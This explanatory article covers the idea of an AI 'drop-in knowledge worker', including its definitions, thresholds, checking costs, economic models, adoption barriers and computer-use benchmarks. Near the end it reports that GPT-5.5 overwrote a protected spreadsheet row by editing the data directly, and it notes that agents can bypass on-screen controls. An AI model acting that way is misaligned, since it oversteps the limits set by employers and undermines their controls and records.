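# The drop-in knowledge worker: AI that can take over a computer and do routine office work

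## What a drop-in knowledge worker is

A drop-in knowledge worker, also called a "drop-in remote worker", is an AI system that an employer could treat much like a new member of staff. The employer would give it a computer, accounts and some instructions, and it would then do most of the job's routine office work to the employer's standard, with no more onboarding and supervision than a new employee needs. "Drop-in" means that the employer does not rebuild the job around the machine. Forecasters use the arrival of such a system as a marker on the way to more powerful AI, and policy writers also use the term. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from some researchers' prediction that "drop-in remote workers" could upend work across sectors, and asks which workers AI might replace and how soon.

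The phrase spread from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He pictured an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages its colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat program) and uses the company's software. It could spend weeks on a large project and finish it alone. He expected something like this by 2027, and he thought firms would find it much easier to adopt than earlier, weaker models.

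The AI models discussed here are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text and that write their output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model used as a chatbot gives one reply and stops. An agent, in the technical sense used here, is the same kind of model running in a loop. It receives a goal, such as finding out why an invoice is still unpaid, and writes an action, such as opening a mailbox. Software carries out the action and returns the result, then the model reads the result and writes the next action, until the task is finished.

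The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools and instructions, and stores notes that the model would otherwise lose. It can also split the work, so that one run of the model drafts a plan and another criticises it. Scaffolds can improve results greatly. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) solved about 2% by itself and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent, according to Aschenbrenner's figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the bare GPT-4 model scored 5% on METR's own agent tasks, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and a version with further training and better tools and scaffolding scored nearly 40%. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a low score may be due to either.

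SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Benchmarks for general office work came later. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, with at least 30 tasks for each occupation. Every task is based on something an experienced professional produced at work. Because such work is hard to grade automatically, the main score comes from human experts who compare the AI's work with a person's.

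### The three missing ingredients

In mid-2024 the best models could write a decent memo but could not do an office worker's job. Aschenbrenner thought they already had most of the raw ability to do it and that three obstacles remained.

He put onboarding first. GPT-4, he wrote, was like a "smart new hire that just showed up 5 minutes ago". It had not read the company's documents or chat history, or talked to anyone on the team. People in that position aren't much use either, but they become useful within a month. He proposed giving models a very long context (the text a model can take into account at one time). Context length had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He gave the example of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google's researchers gave Gemini a dictionary and grammar materials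 for the language, and the model learned to translate into it about as well as a person working from the same materials.

A company's files are harder to learn from than a grammar book, so a model that can learn a language from the book may not be able to learn how a company works from its files. Somebody wrote the grammar to teach, but much of what a new employee needs to know is in old email threads or in a colleague's head, and some of what the files contain is out of date. Aschenbrenner himself noted that a person who studies a textbook and then practises turns short-term learning into lasting skill, while models had no equivalent way to move what they had read in context into their permanent parameters.

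A drop-in worker would also have to work on something for a long time. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens and several months to a few million. By his estimate, GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, before it went off course or got stuck. He suspected the cause was a gap in the training data, since hardly anyone publishes a complete record of their reasoning over a month-long project. Further training might make up for this by teaching a model to notice its own errors, make plans and search among possible solutions.

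He roughly estimated that a ten-thousandfold increase in the computing power a model uses while thinking might be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in the computing power used to train it, which is very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The ratio comes from a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, and he was right to qualify it with an "if". A game of Hex ends with a winner, so a program can check whether the extra thinking helped, but an office project often ends without any such signal.

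Aschenbrenner thought the last ingredient, computer use, was the most straightforward. A chatbot in 2024 was like a person who could only exchange text messages, while a colleague also joins video calls, reads shared documents, sends emails and works in the company's applications. He expected that once models could take in images as well as text, developers would let them operate a computer as people do instead of building a separate connection for every tool. He added that this would be of limited value unless models could also keep working on a task for a long time.

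His list leaves out cost and includes reliability only as part of thinking for longer, but both matter a good deal to an employer.

### Earlier and rival definitions

The idea is much older than the phrase. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the passage, which says that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 occupations from a US job listing includes a financial examiner, a paralegal and a proofreader, but also a roofer's helper, a dishwasher and a home health aide. About half the jobs in the sample require physical work, so passing the full employment test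 would take much more than a drop-in knowledge worker could do.

Nilsson then relaxed his wording. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, he decided that the machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. He did this partly because some jobs disappear, as making buggy whips did. New jobs also appear, and Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The relaxed version has the further advantage of separating what an AI can do from what employers, regulators and customers will let it do.

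OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" sets the bar above human level, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable performance. "Most" allows for large gaps in what the systems can do, and the charter does not specify whether to measure "most" in jobs, hours or wages.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transformed the economy, making it double every two and a half years instead of every 25. The report used the idea of a "virtual professional". A year later, in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does "about as well and about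 as cheaply and quickly as the human worker could". Cotra thought this would be slightly more than enough to transform the economy. She did not expect anyone to build exactly that. She thought a real system would probably be superhuman at some things and weak at others, and could still transform the economy.

Some definitions include a limit on cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest, uses the organisers' definition of AGI as an AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The essay sets this limit at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the model, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the task needs one. A robot that could do most manual labour but cost too much to replace low-wage workers would not count.

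Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set the most demanding standard of the group in an October 2024 essay. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can use every interface available to a remote worker: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It works at ten to a hundred times human speed.

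| Definition | Whose work sets the standard | How much of the work | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Someone who does the job acceptably | The ordinary jobs of humans, physical ones included | Not specified |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Humans, whom the AI must outperform | Most economically valuable work | Not specified |
| Cotra's virtual human (2021) | A human worker | The range of remote work | About the same as a human's |
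| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* | Humans | Nearly all valuable tasks, physical ones included | At most $25 an hour |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker | A human colleague | Jobs that people can do remotely | Not specified |
| Amodei's powerful AI (2024) | A Nobel laureate | Anything a person can do through a computer | 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Drop-in knowledge worker | A competent employee | Most routine office work | Competitive with an employee |

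The drop-in knowledge worker is the least ambitious entry in the table, and people often confuse it with the entries next to it. Within a few pages, Aschenbrenner moves from a remote worker to an AGI that automates "basically all cognitive jobs", then says that by AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. These are different achievements. Processing a firm's invoices doesn't require the ability of a Nobel laureate, and a system with that ability would still be unsuitable if it lost one invoice in twenty. OpenAI's five-level scale of 2024 separated the two by ranking agents below "innovators".

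Breadth is also a demanding condition. MIRI suggested making Nilsson's test precise by writing a vocational exam for every important job, but conceded that this would be a little unfair, because no single person could pass a long list of such exams. Requiring an AI to do "most routine office work" is unfair in the same way, though less so. Each copy of the AI fills only one post, but the same system has to be able to work for an insurance office, a town hall and a shipping agent.

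The term needs a strict definition because a machine can do a task well without the broader ability the task seems to require. In 1958 Allen Newell and two colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort, but the machines that later succeeded were good only at chess. MIRI tells a similar story about Google's early driverless car, which got around partly because the company had precisely mapped almost every road in advance. An employer could do much the same for an AI clerk by rewriting every form and procedure until the machine could follow them. The AI might then send out invoices correctly, but it would not be a drop-in worker.

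### Knowledge work, and two meanings of "routine"

The management writer Peter Drucker introduced the term "knowledge worker" in 1959 for people who earn their living by applying what they know rather than by making or moving things. Accountants, paralegals, planners and programmers are all knowledge workers. Forty years later, Drucker pointed out that knowledge workers have to begin by asking what their task is, while on an assembly line the task is plain.

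Knowledge work can still be routine, because in most offices somebody settled Drucker's question long ago. The payroll, for example, has to go out on the 25th and the figures have to agree. The task may take skill and experience, but everyone concerned can recognise a finished payroll. For the milestone, "routine" has its everyday meaning of recurring work whose goal and standard the organisation already knows.

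Economists use "routine" differently. In a 2003 paper on how computers had changed the demand for skills, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly are routine in this sense. Driving a truck is not, even if the driver always takes the same road, because nobody could write down the rules for it. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made people more productive in other tasks.

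Some office work is routine in the everyday sense but not in the economists' sense. A clerk may write ten replies a week to suppliers complaining about late payments, but economists count this work as non-routine because no one has managed to write explicit rules that cover what suppliers actually complain about. Ordinary software has been taking over the rule-bound part of clerical work for half a century, and much of what remains is there because it couldn't be reduced to rules. A language model learns from examples and doesn't need the rules in advance, which is why people think it might be able to do the remaining work. It is also why an old finding about "routine jobs" may be of little use in judging which jobs AI could do now.

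A drop-in worker without a body can do only jobs that a person could do from home. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs meet this condition. They used survey data on what each occupation involves to rule out those that require, for instance, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. The remaining jobs account for 46% of wages because they pay better than average. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has more recently estimated the share of tasks rather than jobs. Its *Consequences of automating remote work* puts the share of US job tasks that people can do entirely from home, with a computer and an internet connection, at about 34%.

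The two numbers are similar but measure different things. A nurse writes up notes, which is a remote task in a job that is not remote, and a lawyer who mostly works from home may still have to appear in court. Both numbers are also rough upper limits, since they include original research and running companies as well as routine work.

### Six thresholds

Whether an AI can do a job depends on the range of tasks it can handle, the quality of its work, its reliability, its independence, its ability to learn the job, and its cost. A system may pass on four of these six and still be useless because of the other two. One ordinary piece of office work is enough to illustrate all six.

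Every month a company has to work out what it earned, spent and owes before it can report its figures. Accountants call this the month-end close, and an accounts clerk does much of the routine work. The clerk checks each line of the bank statement against the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, and makes sure supplier invoices are recorded in the right month. When goods have arrived without a bill, the clerk enters an estimate of the cost, known as an accrual. The clerk also has to ask colleagues for missing receipts. Finally, the finance manager asks why freight costs rose by a third, and the clerk finds out and writes a two-sentence explanation. Suppose all this takes one clerk a working week.

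The range of tasks is wider than the job title suggests. The clerk works in an accounting package, a bank's website, several spreadsheets, a mailbox and a folder of badly scanned paper, and sometimes uses the phone. If an AI can manage everything except the bank's website, somebody still has to do that part of the job. It therefore matters a lot whether one counts tasks or jobs. A system that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every office job in the country, with a different tenth missing each time, would score 90% by a count of tasks but zero by Nilsson's count of jobs.

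The work is good enough if the employer would use it without redoing it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which a staff member tried AI on tasks from their job, counts a task as complete only when the product is "good enough for me to want to use it in practice". This standard differs from the side-by-side comparison in *GDPval*, because a manager might have to rewrite even the better of two reports, or might be able to use either one. In the month-end close, the standard changes from one line to the next. An accrual is an estimate, so a sensible approximation will do, but a bank reconciliation that is out by four dollars is unfinished, because the four dollars may be what remains after two large mistakes nearly cancel out.

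Reliability is how consistently the AI does work it is capable of doing well. Suppose the monthly close involves 200 separate entries and decisions, and the AI gets each of them right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance of a month with no errors is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. At 99.9% accuracy, it rises to 82%. Human clerks also make mistakes, so bookkeeping has checks, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement. The raw error rate overstates the danger from mistakes that these checks catch, but understates the danger from those they miss. A wrong accrual can leave every total in balance, and nothing in the ledger will show that a paid invoice was forged.

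An AI's independence depends on how long it can work without help and how much help it then needs. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, the clerk's week is about 240,000 tokens of thought. The AI also has to keep track of unfinished work, because much of the week is spent waiting for replies. The clerk writes to the warehouse on Monday, turns to something else, gets half an answer on Wednesday and has to remember what the question was. The AI can ask for help along the way, as new employees do, provided its questions are ones a sensible new colleague would ask. A finance manager would worry more about a clerk who never asked any questions than about one who asked several. The staff member at Epoch AI made a similar allowance, giving the AI two rounds of comments on one of the tasks while it did the others alone.

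A drop-in worker also has to learn the job. By the third month a human clerk knows that one haulier always bills late and in the wrong currency, and that the finance manager likes to see freight under cost of sales. Nobody wrote these things down. The clerk was corrected once on each, and the monthly close went faster afterwards. An agent whose parameters stay fixed needs another way to retain such corrections, or it will repeat its first-month mistakes every month. Usually the scaffold saves notes and puts them back into the context next time. Notes may be enough to deal with the haulier, but it is less clear that they can replace the judgement a person builds up over a year of closes. Aschenbrenner described this gap when he compared reading a textbook with practising from it.

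The remaining threshold is cost, which depends on more than the price of running the model. The contest essay's figure of $25 an hour is close to what a bookkeeping clerk earns in the US, and at that rate the close costs about $1,000 when a person does it. Suppose the AI does it for $100 in computing charges, and a finance manager whose time costs $60 an hour has to check the result. The AI is cheaper as long as the checking takes less than 15 hours. An employer can therefore make up for poor reliability with more review, but only until review and computing together cost more than the clerk did. Even a large fall in the price of computing would hardly change that limit. If the AI in this example ran for free, the limit would rise from 15 hours of checking to just under 17.

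## Why it matters whether an AI fits a job unchanged

A company that installs new software usually has to change how it works to suit the software. It cleans up old data, rewrites procedures and retrains staff, which can cost more than the software. Aschenbrenner expected that every AI model between GPT-4 and the drop-in worker would likewise need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work on workflows and infrastructure, before it produced much economic value. A drop-in worker would need hardly any, because companies already know how to take on a new employee.

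Aschenbrenner concluded that if the tedious work takes longer than the technical progress, firms will still be fitting in earlier models when the drop-in worker arrives. Much of what those models could have done will remain undone, so employers will get that benefit together with whatever the new system adds. The economic effect, which he compared to a sonic boom, could then be close to a jump even if the models had improved steadily.

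For such a jump to happen, four things have to be true. First, earlier models must be hard to integrate, which is the hardest of the four to dispute. Second, the drop-in worker must be easy to integrate. This is partly true by definition, since a system that needed months of fitting in would not count as one, so the open question is whether anybody can build one. Third, integration must be slower than technical progress. This may be true in hospitals but not in software companies, and it could be false everywhere if the models become good at doing the integration work themselves. Fourth, the ability has to arrive in many occupations at about the same time. Aschenbrenner offers little support for this. An AI might well be reliable enough for insurance claims two years before it is reliable enough for payroll, and a series of small jumps in different years would add up to a gradual rise.

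He concluded only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous". He also acknowledged that progress might stall at expert chatbots, and that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

### What checking costs

Integration is only part of the expense, because somebody usually has to check the work as well. Suppose a person needs H hours for a task. An AI tries it first, and the person spends r hours checking the result. With probability p the result is acceptable, and otherwise the person does the task from scratch. The expected human time is

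r + (1 − p) × H.

Take a ten-hour task that needs one hour of checking.

| Share of AI output accepted (p) | Expected human hours | Tasks finished per ten human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

The AI saves time only if p is greater than r/H, here 10%. Above that, each extra percentage point saves another six minutes per task, but output per hour of human work rises slowly at first and then steeply. At 95% acceptance, checking makes up two-thirds of the remaining time, and even a perfect AI would leave one hour of checking per task if somebody still checked everything. Most of the further gain would have to come from checking less, which is reasonable only if the employer trusts the system about as much as its own staff.

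The formula can overestimate human time because people can often repair a rejected draft. If repair takes three hours, human time at 16% acceptance falls from 9.4 hours to about 3.5. It can also underestimate human time because reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose half the output is bad, the reviewer accepts one in ten of the bad pieces, and each of those takes 40 hours to fix later. The expected time is then 7.5 hours instead of 6. The formula also omits computing charges and the time spent writing instructions, and it treats r as fixed, although a report with one subtle mistake may take longer to check than an obviously poor one.

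A user can also reject the output and run the AI again. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume that people do this until the output is acceptable, so the expected time is r/p. The three cases in the table then take 6.3, 2 and 1.1 hours. This assumption makes weak systems look better than they are, because it gives every attempt an independent chance of success. An AI that recorded an invoice in the wrong currency because nobody had told it about the haulier's habits will probably repeat the mistake.

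In the model, a firm can avoid checking every step by giving the AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and checking only the final output. This reduces checking, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In one example, two steps would each take a person 8 hours. Checking takes 6 hours, and the AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time. If the AI is given only one of the steps, it takes 6/0.7, or about 8.6 hours of human time, so the person does that step by hand. If it is given both, it takes 6/0.49, or about 12.2 hours, compared with 16 by hand. The order of the work also matters. If steps that the AI does badly come between these two, the firm in the example doesn't use AI at all.

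In the example, raising the AI's success rate from 50% to 60% changes nothing, but just above 61% the firm gives both steps to the AI at once. The two arrangements cost the same at that point, so the firm's savings start at zero and grow gradually as the AI improves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach the same result for the whole economy. Where automation is continuous, switching from people to machines adds no productivity by itself, and the gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people. Value therefore rises suddenly only if something kept firms from switching when it first became worthwhile. In Aschenbrenner's argument, that obstacle is the cost of integration.

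Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in actual use. They combined data on which tasks people give to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the order of steps in business processes that practitioners had documented. Steps done by AI occurred in unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance, and similar steps in different workflows were more likely to be done by AI when the steps around them were too. For occupations without a documented order, the researchers used a language model to supply one. That part of the evidence is weaker, though the method largely recovered known orders when they tested it.

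### Assistants and autonomous workers

An AI that holds a job has different effects from one that helps a person do it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models the difference with firms in which people differ only in how much they know. Work consists of problems, and a person solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Otherwise they can ask someone who knows more, which takes up the helper's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do the routine work and pass the exceptions to "solvers" above them.

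The model then adds AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the work or give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them cheap help without competing for their jobs. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can direct its work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because it can do everything non-autonomous AI can and more. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

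The effects of autonomous AI depend on whether it knows as much as the routine workers or as much as the solvers. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs* gives the example of a law firm. An AI equal to an average associate lowers associates' pay, and the best associates become partners. An AI equal to a specialist pushes some specialists back into routine work. A drop-in knowledge worker, as defined here, resembles the AI associate. The least knowledgeable people then lose out because they compete with the AI for work and because the best solvers stop working with them and direct AI instead.

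Ide and Talamàs say their model can reconcile studies that find AI helps weaker workers catch up with studies that find it replaces them. The first group may be observing assistants, and the second autonomous systems. But the model assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. It also assumes that an agent asks for help when it can't solve a problem, so nobody has to search its finished work for mistakes it didn't notice.

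### The tasks left to people

Automating most of a job may be worth much less than automating all of it. The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason in 1993, in a model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product depends on ten tasks and each is done at 90% quality, the result is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35% of what it could be. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

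*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. This makes the remaining tasks more valuable, so pay can rise while automation is partial. It also means firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly. A clerk could therefore benefit from an AI that does nine-tenths of the job but be much worse off if it could also do the last tenth.

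Automating that last tenth may not be worth the cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that going from partial to full automation can cost orders of magnitude more than partial automation did, because each gain in accuracy requires more data and computing than the one before. Partial automation is therefore often cheapest in the long run. However, the estimates come from computer vision, and a developer that sells one general model to thousands of firms can spread the cost of accuracy much more widely.

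The effect on a whole economy depends on how well plentiful office work can make up for scarce work of other kinds. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the remaining scarce tasks limit total output however abundant the others become. Epoch AI used this framework to estimate the effect of AI automating all remote work. It started from its 34% figure for remote work, multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and assumed that about half the people displaced would move to other work. Estimated US output roughly doubled with σ at 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with σ at 10.

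With σ at 0.5, as in the lower result, unlimited remote work can raise output only to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level, because the other 66% of work is unchanged. If half the displaced workers then move into that other work, it grows by about a quarter and output reaches 1.9 times its starting level. So even the pessimistic doubling depends partly on office workers finding and learning other jobs.

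Epoch AI thought the higher result more likely. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, and output fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. This is weak evidence for a high σ, because the pandemic moved the same people from offices to their homes, which reveals little about whether a vast supply of remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders. Epoch AI conceded that many of the tasks may have been remote all along, but argued that this would also make the effect of automation large.

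In its data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. In most of the others, an AI without a body would leave part of the job undone, so the employer would have to redesign the job instead of dropping the AI into it.

Jones and Tonetti take the other side of the argument about σ. They call the scarce tasks "weak links", and in their model even infinite output of every other task leaves total output finite. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. When Jones and Tonetti simulated automation continuing on its historical path, annual growth reached only 2.5% by 2075. When they made the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes became infinite around 2060, but only once machines had taken over the last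 weak links. They estimated how many tasks automation had taken over in the past by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come much sooner than Jones allows, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. This is partly a disagreement about whether drop-in workers are coming. Past machines each took over a few tasks, while a drop-in worker would remove many weak links at once. However, Epoch AI's estimate assumes that AI automates all remote work, including research and management. An AI that did only routine office work would leave weak links both inside and outside the office.

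### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that models could not replace employees because they had no good way to learn the unwritten knowledge people gain in a job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours getting them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. A model would begin to learn his taste during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

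Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No notes would be good enough for the next student to play Charlie Parker. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, models could automate white-collar tasks within five years, because companies could collect training data for each task.

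In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel answered with the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agreed, but said that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, that she will have some other small task next week, and that nobody will build a training programme for each one. This also limits Ide and Talamàs's assumption that AI can learn unwritten knowledge from examples. AI may learn knowledge common to a whole profession this way, but there are few examples of one firm's habits.

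The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Patel's June essay that models could learn from trial and feedback much as people do. They were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he thought these differences were a matter of degree and already shrinking. He also thought that some other weakness, such as confusion during long tasks, usually held models back. Patel's ratings are out of date because his examples came from models well over a year old, but it is still an open question how an AI retains what one employer teaches it.

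Patel expected the value of AI to jump sharply once it could learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. But he also expected developers to release poor versions of this ability first and improve them over several years, which would give employers time to adjust.

### Slow adoption, access and liability

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a sudden improvement in AI would not cause a sudden economic jump, because AI affects the economy only after companies have turned models into products and organisations have changed their habits to use them. The benefits of electric power hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them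 around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

One reply is that the electric motor was not a drop-in technology. Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities, and borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and a truly human-like AI would too. This is a good reply about ability, but an immigrant fills one post in a company that has already decided to hire someone, and can open a bank account, sign a contract and be sued. A firm replacing 300 clerks with AI would be reorganising a department, however well each copy did its work.

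A new accounts clerk gets a login to the company's bank because the bank, the auditor and the employer all have procedures for people. Narayanan and Kapoor note that organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and that the law may restrict such sharing in fields such as healthcare. Many firms also have one person enter an invoice and another approve the payment. If copies of the same model do both, they may make the same mistake, which makes the second check much less useful. When a forged invoice gets through, somebody has to bear the loss, and a manager cannot dismiss or prosecute the software.

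Institutions have reasons for moving slowly. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using doctors' diagnoses to predict the disease. Still, many such obstacles need solving only once. After a bank has worked out how to give one AI agent limited access to an account, it can do the same for thousands. Legal delays could even make adoption more sudden when it came, since the models would keep improving while firms waited.

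By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had moved some of their argument from the speed of adoption to the content of jobs. Their *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) describes knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the executing, but they think better models alone will not automate the deciding or the delivering. Narayanan said in an interview that AI would do any task people can specify precisely enough, leaving them the "interstitial tasks" that nobody has specified, including working out what to do next (quoted in Kling, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, 2026).

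Much of routine office work is easy to specify, because the organisation already knows the goal and the standard, but some of it is not. In the month-end close, for example, matching bank lines to the ledger is easy to specify, but deciding what to do when someone at the warehouse answers only half a question is harder. Someone has to do both before the accounts are finished.

### An employee or a tool

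Some critics think the employee is the wrong model for AI. A company designs a job around what one person can do in a working week, which may be a poor guide to what the company needs. An AI clerk that took over an accounts job unchanged would still email the warehouse for delivery notes and do the accounts at the end of the month. In a finance system designed from scratch, the warehouse's system would send the data automatically, and the accounts might stay up to date all month instead of needing a week's work at the end.

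This complaint also raises a safety concern. Developers who aim for a substitute employee have a reason to build systems that pursue goals independently and have broad access to a company's accounts, even where a narrower tool would do. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to remain a tool under human control. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written on the future of AI, has long proposed a related alternative in which many specialised services each do a bounded task and none needs to behave like a general-purpose agent.

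Redesigning work around a tool is slow and expensive, and a drop-in worker is supposed to make that unnecessary. A large company may find the redesign worthwhile for a task it does a million times a year. A small company with a single accounts clerk probably won't commission a new finance system, but it might well use an AI that could work with its existing one.

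## Tests of operating a computer

The last of the three ingredients Aschenbrenner found missing in 2024 was computer use, where an agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does.

Suppose the agent has to enter a supplier's invoice in an accounting program. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the instructions and a record of earlier steps. The model finds the "New invoice" button on the screen and writes an action, such as a click 840 pixels from the left edge and 212 from the top. The scaffold performs the click, waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot. This shows whether the invoice form has opened, and the model writes the next action, perhaps typing the supplier's name. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a step limit.

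Agents used to have serious trouble finding the right place to click. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of this skill, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can also recover from many missed clicks, because the next screenshot shows that nothing happened.

Timing is harder, since the screen can change while the model is computing its next action. In one test task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a travel website. People can close it easily, but the agent clicks where the close button was, and by then the button has moved.

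### Ways around the screen

An agent can often do the job without looking at the screen. On the command line, it types text instructions to the operating system or writes a short script. Scripts are well suited to repetitive work. One can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet at once, which would take a person several minutes of clicking and typing. But a script that edits a file directly also bypasses the program that normally manages the file. In a purchase-order task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed a spreadsheet's underlying data and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

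A program interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another, such as "create an invoice with these fields". An agent that uses an API doesn't have to find buttons or read blurred digits on a screen. However, the software company has to offer the interface and the employer has to grant access to it, and many older systems have none. The work is still not easy without a screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes AutomationBench, which puts an agent in a simulated company with interfaces to 47 applications. The agent has to find the right requests and follow the company's policy documents. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model passes 51.4% of these tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 53.9%.

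Web pages and many desktop programs also contain a structured list of their buttons, fields and labels, mainly for blind users' screen readers. *Agent S* (2024) gave models this list together with screenshots. The list supplies exact names and positions, but only for items the developer has labelled, and it helps little with a chart or a scanned receipt.

Using the screen is the slowest way for an AI to operate software, but it works with almost anything a person can use, so a business may not need custom connections for the AI, as TechRadar pointed out.

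Agents mix the routes, and models differ in how much they use each. In one set of long tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, program interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. An employer may accept any route to a correct ledger, but it should care if the agent skips a control, because a warning or an approval step may appear only on the screen.

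### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (2024) became the standard test of computer use. It has 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as exporting a spreadsheet or adding page numbers to a document. For each task, a script prepares the computer, the agent attempts the task, and another script checks only the final state of the files and settings.

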